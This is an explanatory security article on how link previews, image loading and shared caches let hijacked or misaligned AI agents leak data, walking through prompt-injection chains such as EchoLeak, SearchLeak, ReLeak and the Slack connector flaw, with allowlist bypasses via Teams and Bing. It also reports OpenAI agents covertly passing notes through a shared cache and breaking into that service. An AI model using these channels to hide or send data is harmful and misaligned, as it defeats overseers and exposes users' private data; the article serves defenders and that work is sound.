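# Ambient platform features as hidden channels for misaligned or hijacked AI agents

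## What is an ambient platform feature?

An AI agent that works through a chat service such as Slack or Telegram answers its user by posting messages. If a message contains a web address, the chat service often fetches that address straight away to show a title and picture underneath. The server at that address receives the request even though nobody has clicked the link, and if the agent wrote a password into the address, whoever runs the server can now read it. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, published by the security company PromptArmor in February 2026, found that OpenClaw, a popular agent program, was vulnerable to this kind of leak in its default Telegram set-up.

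The preview is an example of an ambient platform feature, a function of the surrounding software that acts automatically on what an agent reads, writes or stores, without the agent calling it as a tool. Other examples are image loading, name lookups, logging, notifications and file caching. Most of these features are older than AI agents and have ordinary uses. They become a security problem when an outsider has taken control of the agent, or when the agent pursues aims that nobody gave it, because information can then move through them while each of the agent's steps looks routine. A hidden channel, which security texts call a "covert channel", is a path that carries information although nobody built or approved it for that purpose.

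### Agents, tool calls and web requests

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as search, e-mail or a command line. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly defines an agent as a generative model with "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026). *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes some intermediate reasoning and then emits a tool call, a structured request to, say, search an inbox. The scaffolding carries out the request and puts the result into the model's context, the text the model works from. The model reads the result and picks its next step.

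A tool call is an explicit action that the system can record and can hold until a person approves it. But the record covers only the call itself. When an agent posts a message, the log accurately records the post but omits the fetch that the chat service makes a moment later.

Exfiltration means moving data to someone who is not entitled to it. On the web, requesting an address can be enough to do this. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser requesting an address also sends the address itself to the site, and that sites commonly log what they receive. Anyone who can choose the address can therefore put data in it. The user may never notice, because software can make the request in the background when it loads an embedded image or previews a link.

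### A three-part test

An ambient feature is acting as a hidden channel when three conditions hold together:

1. The agent's own step is ordinary and permitted, such as posting a message or saving a file.
2. Other software reacts to that step automatically, with no further request from the agent.
3. The reaction moves information across a boundary that somebody meant to keep, for instance between a company and the open internet.

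A flaw from July 2025 meets all three criteria. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in a connector, no longer supported, that let agents use Slack. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The agent posted a message, as it was meant to, and Slack's preview bots fetched the link in it. That request carried private data to an outside server. Software developer Simon Willison (2024) had passed on security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning about such previews almost a year earlier.

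Permissions that sound harmless can make the second condition easy to miss. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running list of such cases, describes one from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The product let its agent send e-mail to the user's own inbox without approval, but those messages could contain images hosted elsewhere. When the user opened a message, the software displaying it requested the images, and those requests could carry data to an attacker.

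Under this test, an agent's deliberate call to a web tool is an explicit action, even when the call leaks data. In July 2026, Willison reported a vulnerability in the tool that Anthropic's Claude uses to fetch web pages. The tool refused addresses the model had composed itself, but it followed links found in pages it had already fetched, so a hostile site could learn personal details from the links the agent chose. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability. This was a hidden channel, but it didn't involve an ambient feature, because every step was a tool call and a complete log of those calls would have contained the whole leak.

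Exploits mark the other edge of the category. An agent that breaks a service through a software flaw fails the first condition, because nobody permitted the step. The usual remedy also differs, since a vendor can patch a flaw, whereas a preview bot that fetches a link is working as designed. The boundary isn't always clear. The Slack case has a vulnerability number although the bots worked as designed, and some real incidents involve both permitted use and exploits. In 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in its research environment had left one another notes in a shared package cache, using credentials the company had given them, and that agents later broke into the same service through real vulnerabilities.

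### Hijacked and misaligned agents

An outsider usually takes control of an agent by prompt injection, Simon Willison's term for placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that language models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably rank those instructions by who wrote them. The user's request and the contents of a web page end up in one sequence of text. If a page that the user wants summarised contains an instruction to forward private e-mail, the model may follow it or ignore it, because models do not behave identically every time. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, which can harm a user who asked for nothing improper, from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into producing what it should refuse.

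The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the analogy is falsely reassuring, because a language model doesn't separate the two. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* instead calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with real authority that someone with less authority can persuade it to use. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's researchers as saying that the attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

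Test results give that view some support. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. That is a low bar with so many attempts, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed, so the result does not mean they are equally vulnerable. It does mean that defenders should plan for the model to follow an attacker's instructions at some point.

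A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted in material it reads. A misaligned agent pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, with no outsider involved. CAISI's request for information lists attacks through hostile data separately from uncompromised models that "pursue misaligned objectives". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes four reasons an agent may take a dangerous action: an injection hijacked it, it misjudged the consequences, it was overeager and went past what the user would have approved, or it had a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see the last of these in practice.

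CAISI's category of misalignment is broader than that. It also includes specification gaming, where a model meets the literal terms of its task in a way nobody wanted, which is much closer to what OpenAI found. Its agents built an unauthorised communication system while trying to finish the evaluations and training tasks they had been set, with no evident larger purpose.

The surrounding software behaves the same way whatever the cause. A preview bot fetches the address in a message whether the agent wrote it because of a stranger's e-mail or because of its own persistence. A control on the feature can therefore work against both kinds of agent. Anthropic reasons similarly about its own product, where the defence is to block the action whichever of the four causes led to it.

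Hijacked and misaligned agents are likely to leave different evidence, however. If an agent was hijacked, there should be planted text somewhere in what it read, and usually a destination that the attacker controls. The agent may also turn abruptly away from the user's task. A misaligned agent may leave none of these traces. It may send data to another agent or a shared folder, and the incident may start with only a blocked task and a credential within reach. Anthropic observes that overeager behaviour is hard to catch because the agent's reasoning shows excessive problem-solving rather than hostility. A filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions has nothing to detect in such a case.

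### Three directions

Hidden channels run in three directions, depending on which boundary the information crosses.

- Outward channels send data out, as when a chat service fetches a link that has a secret written into it.
- Inward channels bring untrusted text in, as when an assistant previews a page automatically and the page's description enters the model's context.
- Sideways channels pass information between agents meant to be separate, as when one leaves a note in a shared package cache and another reads it.

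The inward direction is the easiest of these to overlook, because nothing seems to leave. Lan and colleagues call the resulting attack implicit prompt injection. The system pulls in the hostile text by itself, often from page titles and descriptions that the user never sees, whereas in the more familiar "indirect" prompt injection the text sits in a document or page that the user asked for. Lan and colleagues built a test agent on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and had it summarise malicious pages in 480 runs. The agent sent out sensitive data in roughly 89 per cent of the runs. A safety check that looked only at the agent's final answer missed 95 per cent of the successful attacks.

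The first figure should not be applied to current commercial agents, because the model was small and the experimenters put the secrets directly in its context and fed it raw page text. The second figure is more useful because it depends less on how easily the model is fooled. A check on the final answer misses a leak that happens before the agent gives that answer. The experiment also shows how the categories combine. The attack used an ambient feature, the automatic preview, only to get in. To send the secrets out, the agent called a web-request tool, which is an explicit action that a network control could have stopped.

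### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem long predates AI agents. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can give confidential data to somebody else's program and be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. The program needs the data to do its work, so blocking its access to other files does not prevent a leak. Lampson also pointed out that a program that leaks data will generally leave no sign of it, whereas one that does its job badly leaves wrong results as evidence.

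Lampson listed the escape routes he could think of and sorted them into three groups. Storage channels are places kept by the supervisor (roughly, today's operating system), such as temporary files, where the confined program can write data that another program later reads. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. The owner must see the bill, and its exact amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Covert channels were never intended to transfer information. For example, a program can make the whole machine run slower or faster, and another program can read the changes as a signal.

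The old categories fit modern cases fairly well. A shared package cache is a storage channel. A web address in a chat message resembles the bill, because it is an output with a proper purpose that can also carry extra information. The Slack and Copilot leaks didn't need a channel as subtle as system load. But one of Lampson's remarks about the subtle cases comes closest to the idea of an ambient feature. He says that even the "implicit supervisor calls" that result from moving data in and out of memory, or from sharing processor time, can cause trouble. The system makes these calls for a program without an explicit request.

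Usage has since shifted, and the US standards institute NIST now counts storage channels as covert. Its entry *covert storage channel* describes a system feature that one party writes to and another reads. Its general entry, *covert channel*, requires that the transfer violate security policy without exceeding anyone's access rights, which is close to the first condition of the test above. The general entry also limits the channel to the inside of a system and assumes two cooperating parties. That definition fits poorly when a preview request goes to a stranger's server, so "hidden channel" has to be the wider term.

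Lampson's remedies fit AI agents less well. Total isolation would work, but Lampson called it impractical, and it plainly is for an agent whose job is to answer messages. Another remedy is to let the customer determine everything that enters each channel. Both this and defending the supervisor depend on finding the channels first, and Lampson doubted that anyone could find them rigorously in a system "of even moderate complexity". A less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage is to limit how much a channel can carry.

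Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that this fallback weakens when the sender is a capable agent. Ordinary programs don't look for the most damaging fact in a record, but an agent can. If the receiver can work out which fact that is, the channel only has to carry its value. Whether a person has a certain diagnosis, or is likely to default on a loan, fits in a single bit, so even a web address with room for only a few characters may leak too much. A cap on capacity therefore limits the harm only if the sender is not strategic, or the two parties lack the shared understanding to settle on the same fact, or the cap is below the information content of that fact. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested by experiment in the paper. The old reasoning still holds where the damage is spread over many bits, as it would be with a long document.

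### The lethal trifecta

The most widely used rule of thumb for hijacked agents is what Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then plant instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to read the private data and send it out. Willison distrusts products that promise to detect such attacks, because catching 95 per cent of them is a failing grade when the attacker can keep trying. The reliable defence is to remove one of the three parts, and Willison considers external communication generally the easiest to remove.

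It is hard to be sure that an agent has no way to send data out. Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads mail and internal documents, and gives it no browser and no means of writing to outsiders. A review of its tools finds private data and untrusted content, but no way for data to leave. Then somebody connects the assistant to a chat service that previews links, or displays its answers in a window that loads images. Data can now leave through these features, even though the list of tools has not changed. Much the same happened with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that was "zero-click", meaning the victim only had to use the product normally. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), the data left through an image that the product loaded as it displayed an answer.

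This is consistent with the rule, since Willison counts image loads and clickable links as ways for data to leave, and calls the possible routes "almost limitless". The mistake occurs when a reviewer counts only the agent's tools and overlooks the rest of the system. Ambient features can also supply the second part of the trifecta, since an automatic preview exposes the agent to untrusted text that nobody asked it to read.

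The trifecta covers only theft by outsiders. A misaligned agent can act without untrusted content to trigger it. Information sent through a sideways channel stays inside the organisation but reaches an agent that should not have it, so no external communication is needed. OpenAI's agents began exchanging notes without any planted instruction, over a service the company had provided.

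## How can showing an image send data out?

An AI assistant can leak data through a picture in its answer, as EchoLeak showed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. Researchers have since extracted data from Copilot through images twice more, most recently in an attack disclosed on 3 December 2026.

### From formatted text to a web request

A language model produces text, so a chat product needs a written notation for headings, links and pictures. Most products use Markdown, in which a few punctuation marks tell the software how to display the words around them. Suppose a model's answer includes an image with this invented address:

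`https://pictures.example/kettle.png?note=blue-teapot`

1. The model writes the address into its answer and marks it as an image.
2. The chat window converts the Markdown into HTML, the code of web pages, and the address becomes an image element.
3. The browser asks the server at `pictures.example` for `kettle.png` and passes on `note=blue-teapot` as part of the request.
4. The server receives the whole request and, like most web servers, writes it to a log.

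Whoever runs the server can now read the words "blue-teapot", even if the server sends back the wrong image or an error. A hijacked model could have put a line from the user's mailbox there instead. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it only stops others from reading the request on its way, and here the person who should not have the data runs the server that receives it.

The user may notice very little. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the Copilot flaw, that the leak looked to the victim like a broken link or image. As with link previews, a log of the agent's tool calls would not include the request. An investigator who thinks to check a saved copy of the answer can still find the leak, because the copy would contain the address.

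A vendor can try to stop this by filtering what the model reads, so that planted instructions never reach it, and by cleaning the model's answer before the chat window displays it. It can also set a content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a web page may load content from. If the policy does not list `pictures.example` as a source of images, the browser does not send the request. Microsoft's Copilot had all three kinds of protection when researchers found EchoLeak.

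The technique was already about two years old by then. Roman Samoilenko described it in ChatGPT's web version in spring 2023, and in the following months Johann Rehberger demonstrated it in Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's Bard. Vendors mostly responded by blocking images from hosts they did not recognise. OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT in December 2023. But Rehberger had already shown with Bard that such blocks can fail when the public can run code on an approved host. Google allowed images only from its own domains, but it also lets the public run small programs on some of them. Rehberger wrote one that recorded the requests it received, so the data left through an approved address. Google fixed the flaw in October 2023.

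### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Office programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. Before the model answers a question, Copilot searches for related material and adds it to the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can e-mail them, so the search can put a stranger's text in the model's context alongside the company's documents.

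Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security found that one e-mail was enough for an attack. The victim did not have to open it or click on anything, but did have to use Copilot. In a demonstration video described by SC Media, the victim asks Copilot about a subject that the e-mail also mentions, so Copilot retrieves the e-mail. This condition is easy to meet, because people who have Copilot at work ask it about work, and the team found ways to make a match between the question and the e-mail more likely.

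Microsoft's first protection was a classifier, a program trained to recognise instructions that an outsider has planted for the model. It let the e-mail through because the text read like an ordinary message to an employee. Copilot also removed outside links and images from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual Markdown notation. Willison credited Microsoft for the filter and thought the company had forgotten the less common format. The chat window turned the model's text into an image element, which the browser tried to load.

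Here the content security policy did stop the request, because the attacker's server was not on the list. The researchers then searched the approved domains for a service that would make the request for them. They found a SharePoint function that worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and a Teams service that did not require this. The browser sent its request to Teams, which the policy allowed, and the Teams service fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen text.

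The attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved. It could also make Copilot omit the hostile e-mail from its cited sources, so the victim had no obvious clue to where the strange answer came from. Ravia believes no setting available to a company's administrators would have prevented the attack.

According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that the flaw had not affected any customers.

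Researchers used EchoLeak to extract data from a production system in their own tests, but nobody has reported a theft. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in such a system, although similar attacks were demonstrated in 2023. Ravia claims more narrowly that, unlike EchoLeak, earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at hostile material or were strongly limited in the data they could take.

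Ravia also regards the image as a smaller problem than what the article calls an "LLM scope violation", in which an instruction from outside the company makes the model draw on data from inside it. A rule against such violations would work however the data was going to leave, but it would be hard to enforce because Copilot is useful partly for answering questions that need both outside mail and internal documents.

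### SearchLeak

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a leak in Copilot's enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site, so a filter that blocks suspicious domains would have let it pass. The link also contained text for Copilot's search box, which Copilot treated as instructions. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox and wrote the subject line of an e-mail into the address of an image.

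A stolen subject line can be valuable because services often put login codes there, and a code of a few digits can let an attacker into an account while it remains valid. Schroeder de Witt had this sort of case in mind when arguing that a narrow channel can still do serious harm. The attack could also reach calendar entries and any files Copilot had indexed for the user.

Microsoft cleaned Copilot's answers too late to stop the image request. Copilot displays an answer piece by piece while the model is still writing it. The protective step, which made the browser treat any web code in the answer as plain text, ran only after the answer was complete. By then the browser had displayed the unfinished version and requested the image. This is called a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Taler recommends cleaning the output as it is displayed.

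The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing has a search-by-image function that accepts the address of a picture, and its servers fetch the picture to analyse it. Here they fetched the attacker's address, and the subject line arrived in the attacker's log. The policy governs the browser, so it could not block the final request, which came from Bing. This kind of flaw is called server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets somebody else's server to send a request the outsider chose.

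Microsoft assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and fixed it on its own servers, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The company said it had no evidence of malicious use. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team (ThaiCERT), also mentions no reports of active exploitation.

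Accounts of the flaw's severity conflict. Microsoft labelled it "critical" on its own scale but gave it 6.5 out of 10, a medium rating, on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard measure. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high, because the database's staff judged that the attack needed no user interaction. The Next Web disputes this, reporting that the database entry also shows 6.5. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* gives a rating of "10/10 critical", which none of the other accounts supports.

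Under the CVSS formula, a flaw that is easy to attack over a network and exposes confidential data, without altering or disabling anything, scores 7.5 if the attack requires no action from the victim and 6.5 if it does. Since the victim had to click, 6.5 is the better-supported score. It is a poor measure of the possible damage, because a successful attack reached data across the user's whole account.

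### ReLeak

The EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, later showed that an attack through Bing could work without the click. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three new zero-click chains against Copilot. As in EchoLeak, the victim received an e-mail, left it unopened and later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Microsoft's classifier failed again. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot refused direct commands from the e-mail but accepted instructions that resembled legitimate requests.

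In one of the chains, Copilot wrote confidential information into an image's address, the browser automatically sent a request to Bing, and Microsoft's servers forwarded the data to an outside site. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report on the Russian news site SecurityLab, that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but required at least one click. Of the other two chains, one involved Microsoft's background processing of files that Copilot had created and the other involved Copilot's code interpreter, and neither depended on images.

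Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the code interpreter flaw on 17 September, the file processing flaw on 11 November and the image chain, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November, roughly three months after Cato reported it. Cato said it knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

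Only the code interpreter flaw has a confirmed severity score, 8.6 out of 10, and it should not be treated as a score for ReLeak as a whole. Antipov could not confirm public scores for the other two flaws. Their entries in the public catalogue were still empty placeholders when Faisal wrote on 5 December.

### What the content security policy does not check

In all these image leaks, the browser obeyed its content security policy. The policy limits which servers the browser may contact, but not what those servers do afterwards. Both Teams and Bing had functions that fetched an outside address on request, for ordinary uses such as previewing a link or finding similar pictures. If the policy allows even one such service, an attacker can reach any server on the internet through it.

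The NCSC's description of a language model as a "confusable deputy" fits these services too. An outsider could not get a request past the policy, so they had a trusted Microsoft service make it. EchoLeak needed two confused deputies, the model that wrote the address and then the Teams service that fetched it, so correcting either would have stopped the leak.

The version of Copilot's allowlist that Ravia published in 2025 has 29 distinct entries. Eleven are wildcards, which approve every server under a given domain name, including any that Microsoft adds later. One of these wildcards covers Bing, and it had been public for about a year when SearchLeak exploited it.

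The list also suggests why Microsoft did not block every image. It includes hosts for the icons of connected applications and for pictures from LinkedIn, which Copilot presumably had some reason to show. Approving the company's own domains must have looked like a cautious way to allow them. But large companies run many kinds of service under one domain name, and the people who maintain an allowlist may not know what each service does. Taler advises security teams to treat any approved domain as a possible exit for data if its servers fetch addresses that users supply, which requires teams to examine the services behind each entry as well as its name.

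Customers would struggle to detect the leak themselves because the employee's computer contacts only Microsoft, and Microsoft's server then contacts the attacker. The second request never passes through the company's firewall, so the firewall can't block it. ThaiCERT suggests reviewing unusual connections to Bing's image services, which may help with SearchLeak but would not have revealed a leak through Teams. Because customers can't easily detect these leaks, we can conclude less from the lack of known attacks. Reports that no attacks are known come mainly from Microsoft and the companies that found the flaws, and much of the evidence of a theft would be in Microsoft's own server logs.

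### Google's decision to strip external images

Google took a simpler approach with its assistant Gemini. In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy*, published in June 2025, Google's security team wrote that a sanitizer, a program that removes unsafe parts of the model's output, prevents Gemini from displaying images with external addresses. The team concluded that EchoLeak's method did not apply to Gemini.

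If the sanitizer removes the image, the browser sends no request, so it doesn't matter which outside addresses an approved service would fetch. Users lose any pictures from other websites that an answer might have included. That seems a small loss for an assistant that mainly summarises mail and documents.

The sanitizer can still fail in the ways Microsoft's filters did. It has to recognise every notation for an image, which Copilot's filter did not do in EchoLeak, and act before the browser displays anything, unlike the clean-up in SearchLeak. Google must also decide which addresses count as external. The address in Rehberger's attack on Bard belonged to Google, so a rule that allowed all Google addresses would not have blocked it.

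The rule also protects only the products that apply it. In December 2025, Noma Security disclosed GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise that let data leave through an external image and that Google had already fixed. A rule about images does not cover the fonts or whole-page previews that some interfaces load automatically.

Even with these gaps, Google's rule is easier to check than Microsoft's. A tester can give the sanitizer every known way of writing an image and see whether the browser sends anything. Testing a long allowlist properly requires knowing every function of every service it covers, and the result can change whenever one of those services adds a feature.

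### Has too little changed since EchoLeak?

Cato's researchers, quoted by Faisal, concluded that "too little progress has been made". The image chain is the best evidence for this view. SearchLeak became public in June 2026, and Varonis explained that Bing's servers had fetched the attacker's address. By 20 August, Cato had told Microsoft about another leak through Bing. Whatever Microsoft changed in June did not fully stop data from leaking that way.

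The way these attacks fit together may explain why. Taler stresses that SearchLeak needed each of its parts: the instructions in the link, the late clean-up and Bing's fetch function. Microsoft could therefore stop the reported attack with a quick repair to any one of them, but that would leave the others for somebody else to combine with a new way in. One would expect an attack like ReLeak if the Bing function had remained usable after the June fix, although Microsoft may have restricted it in a way that Cato then got around.

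Still, Microsoft deserves some credit for fixing each of these flaws before the finders published the details, without customers having to install anything. Reddy and Gujral write that after EchoLeak, Copilot began to strip embedded images and the less common kind of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations.

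The number of new flaws doesn't measure progress very well either. Copilot had gained the ability to create files and run code, so there was more to attack in 2026 than in 2025. Cato also had better tools for finding flaws. Antipov reports that its researchers directed AI agents that devised tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts. The refusals show that Copilot resisted at least some attempts, but we would need to know how often comparable attacks succeeded in each year to judge whether its defences had improved overall.

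The companies that found the flaws also profit from concern about them. Ravia's article ends by recommending Aim's own protective software, Cato offers AI security products on the site where Simonovich announced ReLeak, and Varonis sells data security. Microsoft acknowledged and fixed the flaws, so these commercial interests give little reason to doubt that the flaws existed. They give more reason to be cautious about the companies' sweeping conclusions.

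Cato's complaint is fair for image leaks, though. Rehberger had shown in 2023 that data can reach an outsider through an approved domain. EchoLeak used this method in Copilot, where it still worked in the summer of 2026.

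## How do link previews carry data?

Google can block external images in Gemini's answers because it controls the interface that displays those answers. When an agent posts its answer to Slack or Telegram, another company's software displays the message and decides whether to fetch the links in it. An ordinary link is then enough for data to leave, even if the agent doesn't write an image.

### Who fetches the page?

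To make a preview, some program has to request the linked page. Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020), a study of popular chat apps, found that the program that does this varies by app.

| Who requests the page | Apps in 2020 | What the site learns besides the address |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's device | iMessage, Viber, WhatsApp, and Signal with previews turned on | The sender's IP address, unless a proxy hides it |
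| The receiver's device | Two apps that Mysk did not name | The receiver's IP address, and so a rough location |
| The service's servers | Slack, Discord, Facebook Messenger, LinkedIn, Zoom and others | The server's IP address and often the name of the preview bot |

Threema, TikTok and WeChat made no previews. Some of these apps have probably changed since 2020, but the differences still matter for agents. Slack's servers request a linked page whether a person or a program posted the link. In WhatsApp, the sender's app makes the preview and attaches it to the message. If the sender is an agent, its software may never make a preview, so nothing requests the page.

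The site receives the full URL, whichever program sends the request. Signal's *I link therefore I am* describes a design in which the app connects through a proxy, which hides the user's IP address from the site and the link from Signal. This would not stop a hijacked agent from leaking data, because the site still receives whatever the agent wrote into the URL.

The request can follow the message almost immediately. When Mysk sent a link to a 2.6-gigabyte file through Instagram, several Facebook servers began downloading it at once and took about 24.7 gigabytes in total. An administrator who deletes a message with a suspicious link a minute later is probably too late.

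Without a preview, an attacker usually has to wait for a user to click a link. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) describes a flaw in Slack's search assistant that could show users a link with private data in its address. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked, so a cautious user had a chance to prevent the leak. A preview bot removes that chance because it fetches the link before the user can judge it.

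Previews can also expose the page behind the link, with no attacker involved. If an agent posts a sharing link that opens a confidential document for anyone who has it, the messaging service may copy some or all of the document. In 2020 Slack's servers downloaded up to 50 megabytes of a linked file, and Slack told Mysk it kept previews for about 30 minutes. Such copying is a minor problem for a company that already trusts Slack with its messages, but a more serious one in an app that promises end-to-end encryption. Mysk found that LINE, which made that promise, sent links from encrypted chats to its own servers to create previews.

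### Why the agent's own chat window may be safe

The protections against image leaks do little to stop leaks through link previews. A content security policy restricts the browser that displays the agent's answer, but in Slack the preview request comes from Slack's servers. A sanitizer that strips images leaves ordinary links in place, and stripping those too would make many answers less useful, since people often want the agent's sources.

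A developer could test the agent's own window thoroughly and find no fault, because the leak begins only when the same answer reaches a different company's app. A firewall that lets the agent contact only Slack doesn't stop the leak either, for the same reason as in the Copilot leaks.

### Slack's two settings

In 2023, Johann Rehberger pointed out on the security blog Embrace The Red that automatic link fetching can leak data, using Discord as the example. In August 2024, the blog's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explained the risk for Slack apps, which are programs that can read and post messages in Slack. Rehberger imagined a chatbot that analyses websites for its users. A hostile page instructs the chatbot to write part of the earlier conversation into a link, and Slack fetches the link to make a preview. To show that Slack fetches links, Rehberger posted a test link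 and found, in the log of the server it pointed to, a request from a program that identified itself as "Slackbot-LinkExpanding".

A program that posts a Slack message can turn off previews of mainly text pages with `unfurl_links` and previews of images, video and audio with `unfurl_media`. Slack's developer guide *Unfurling links in messages* tells developers to set both to false to stop Slack from fetching a link. Slack's servers have to fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to, so a developer who turns off only one setting may make the preview disappear without preventing the request.

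Slack's documentation is inconsistent about whether Slack previews links by default. According to the main text, Slack previews all links in messages from users and apps, but in one example, a link to a text page gets no preview unless the developer asks for one. An older Slack reference page matches the example. This inconsistency concerns what Slack displays, which matters less for security than what its servers fetch. If the servers must fetch a page to learn that it is text, they have already contacted the site by the time Slack decides not to show a preview. A developer therefore can't conclude from a missing preview that no data left.

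Users' preview settings are a weak protection. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* explains how users can hide previews or remove one from a message, which changes what people see in the app. It doesn't suggest that either option stops Slack's servers from fetching the link.

Slack now recognises the risk, and its documentation advises developers to "consider disabling link unfurls" for messages that come from a language model. This is good advice, but previews stay on for developers who haven't read it.

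### Anthropic's Slack connector

Anthropic's Slack connector, the subject of CVE-2025-34072, used neither setting. It was a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools, and Anthropic had published it as an example for other developers. Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, nine months after explaining how to prevent it.

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* shows why a careful administrator might have missed the problem. The administrator could limit the connector to posting in a single private channel. Letting the agent post there without approval would seem safe, since only colleagues could read the messages. Rehberger had Claude Desktop summarise a document and post the summary for a team. Instructions planted in the document made the agent read the latest message in another channel and write it into a link. The agent posted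 the link in the private channel, as its permissions allowed, and Slack's preview bot delivered the message to Rehberger's server.

In another demonstration, a hostile source file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to take an API key (a password for software) from a developer's configuration file and post it to Slack in a link. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, lists three Slack bots. Rehberger found that a link to an image could trigger requests from all three, so the same data could leave several times.

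Anthropic archived the connector on 29 May, two days after the report, although Rehberger could not tell whether the report was the reason. The company did not patch it and agreed that Rehberger could publish the details. The connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, so Rehberger inferred that there might be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. The estimate is uncertain because download counts include repeat and automated downloads. Any existing installation would stay vulnerable until its owner acted. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025) lists no fixed version. The fix takes two lines of code, one for each of Slack's settings.

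The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 probably overstates what Rehberger demonstrated. *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*, from the security company VulnCheck, bases the score on the assumption that an attack can also seriously alter or disable other systems, which a preview request does not do by itself. Rehberger's own score was 7.5. The flaw is still serious at that score, because the leaked API key could give the attacker access to other systems.

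### PromptArmor's test of agents and apps

Rehberger's demonstrations involved Slack, but in February 2026 PromptArmor let volunteers test any combination of agent and messaging app. It ran a website that recorded each preview request and the data in its address. A volunteer could have an agent post a link to the site and then look for a matching request in the public log. Volunteers could "claim" an entry by reporting which agent and app had produced it, and could also report combinations that had produced no request.

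Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click* reports that Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, accounted for the largest share of the recorded fetches. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack and Discord among the affected platforms. OpenClaw was exposed through Telegram in its default configuration, but volunteers reported no fetches when they used it through WhatsApp or Signal. Both of those apps rely on the sender's software to create previews, so the lack of fetches would make sense if OpenClaw's software doesn't create them. A security review of OpenClaw alone therefore couldn't determine whether it leaks data this way, because that depends on the messaging app.

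The rankings are weak evidence of which products are most dangerous. A large share for Teams could mean that many people tested Teams, or that a few people tested it many times. PromptArmor also relied on volunteers to identify their agents correctly. A combination that produced no request may be safe by design, or the volunteer's administrator may have turned previews off.

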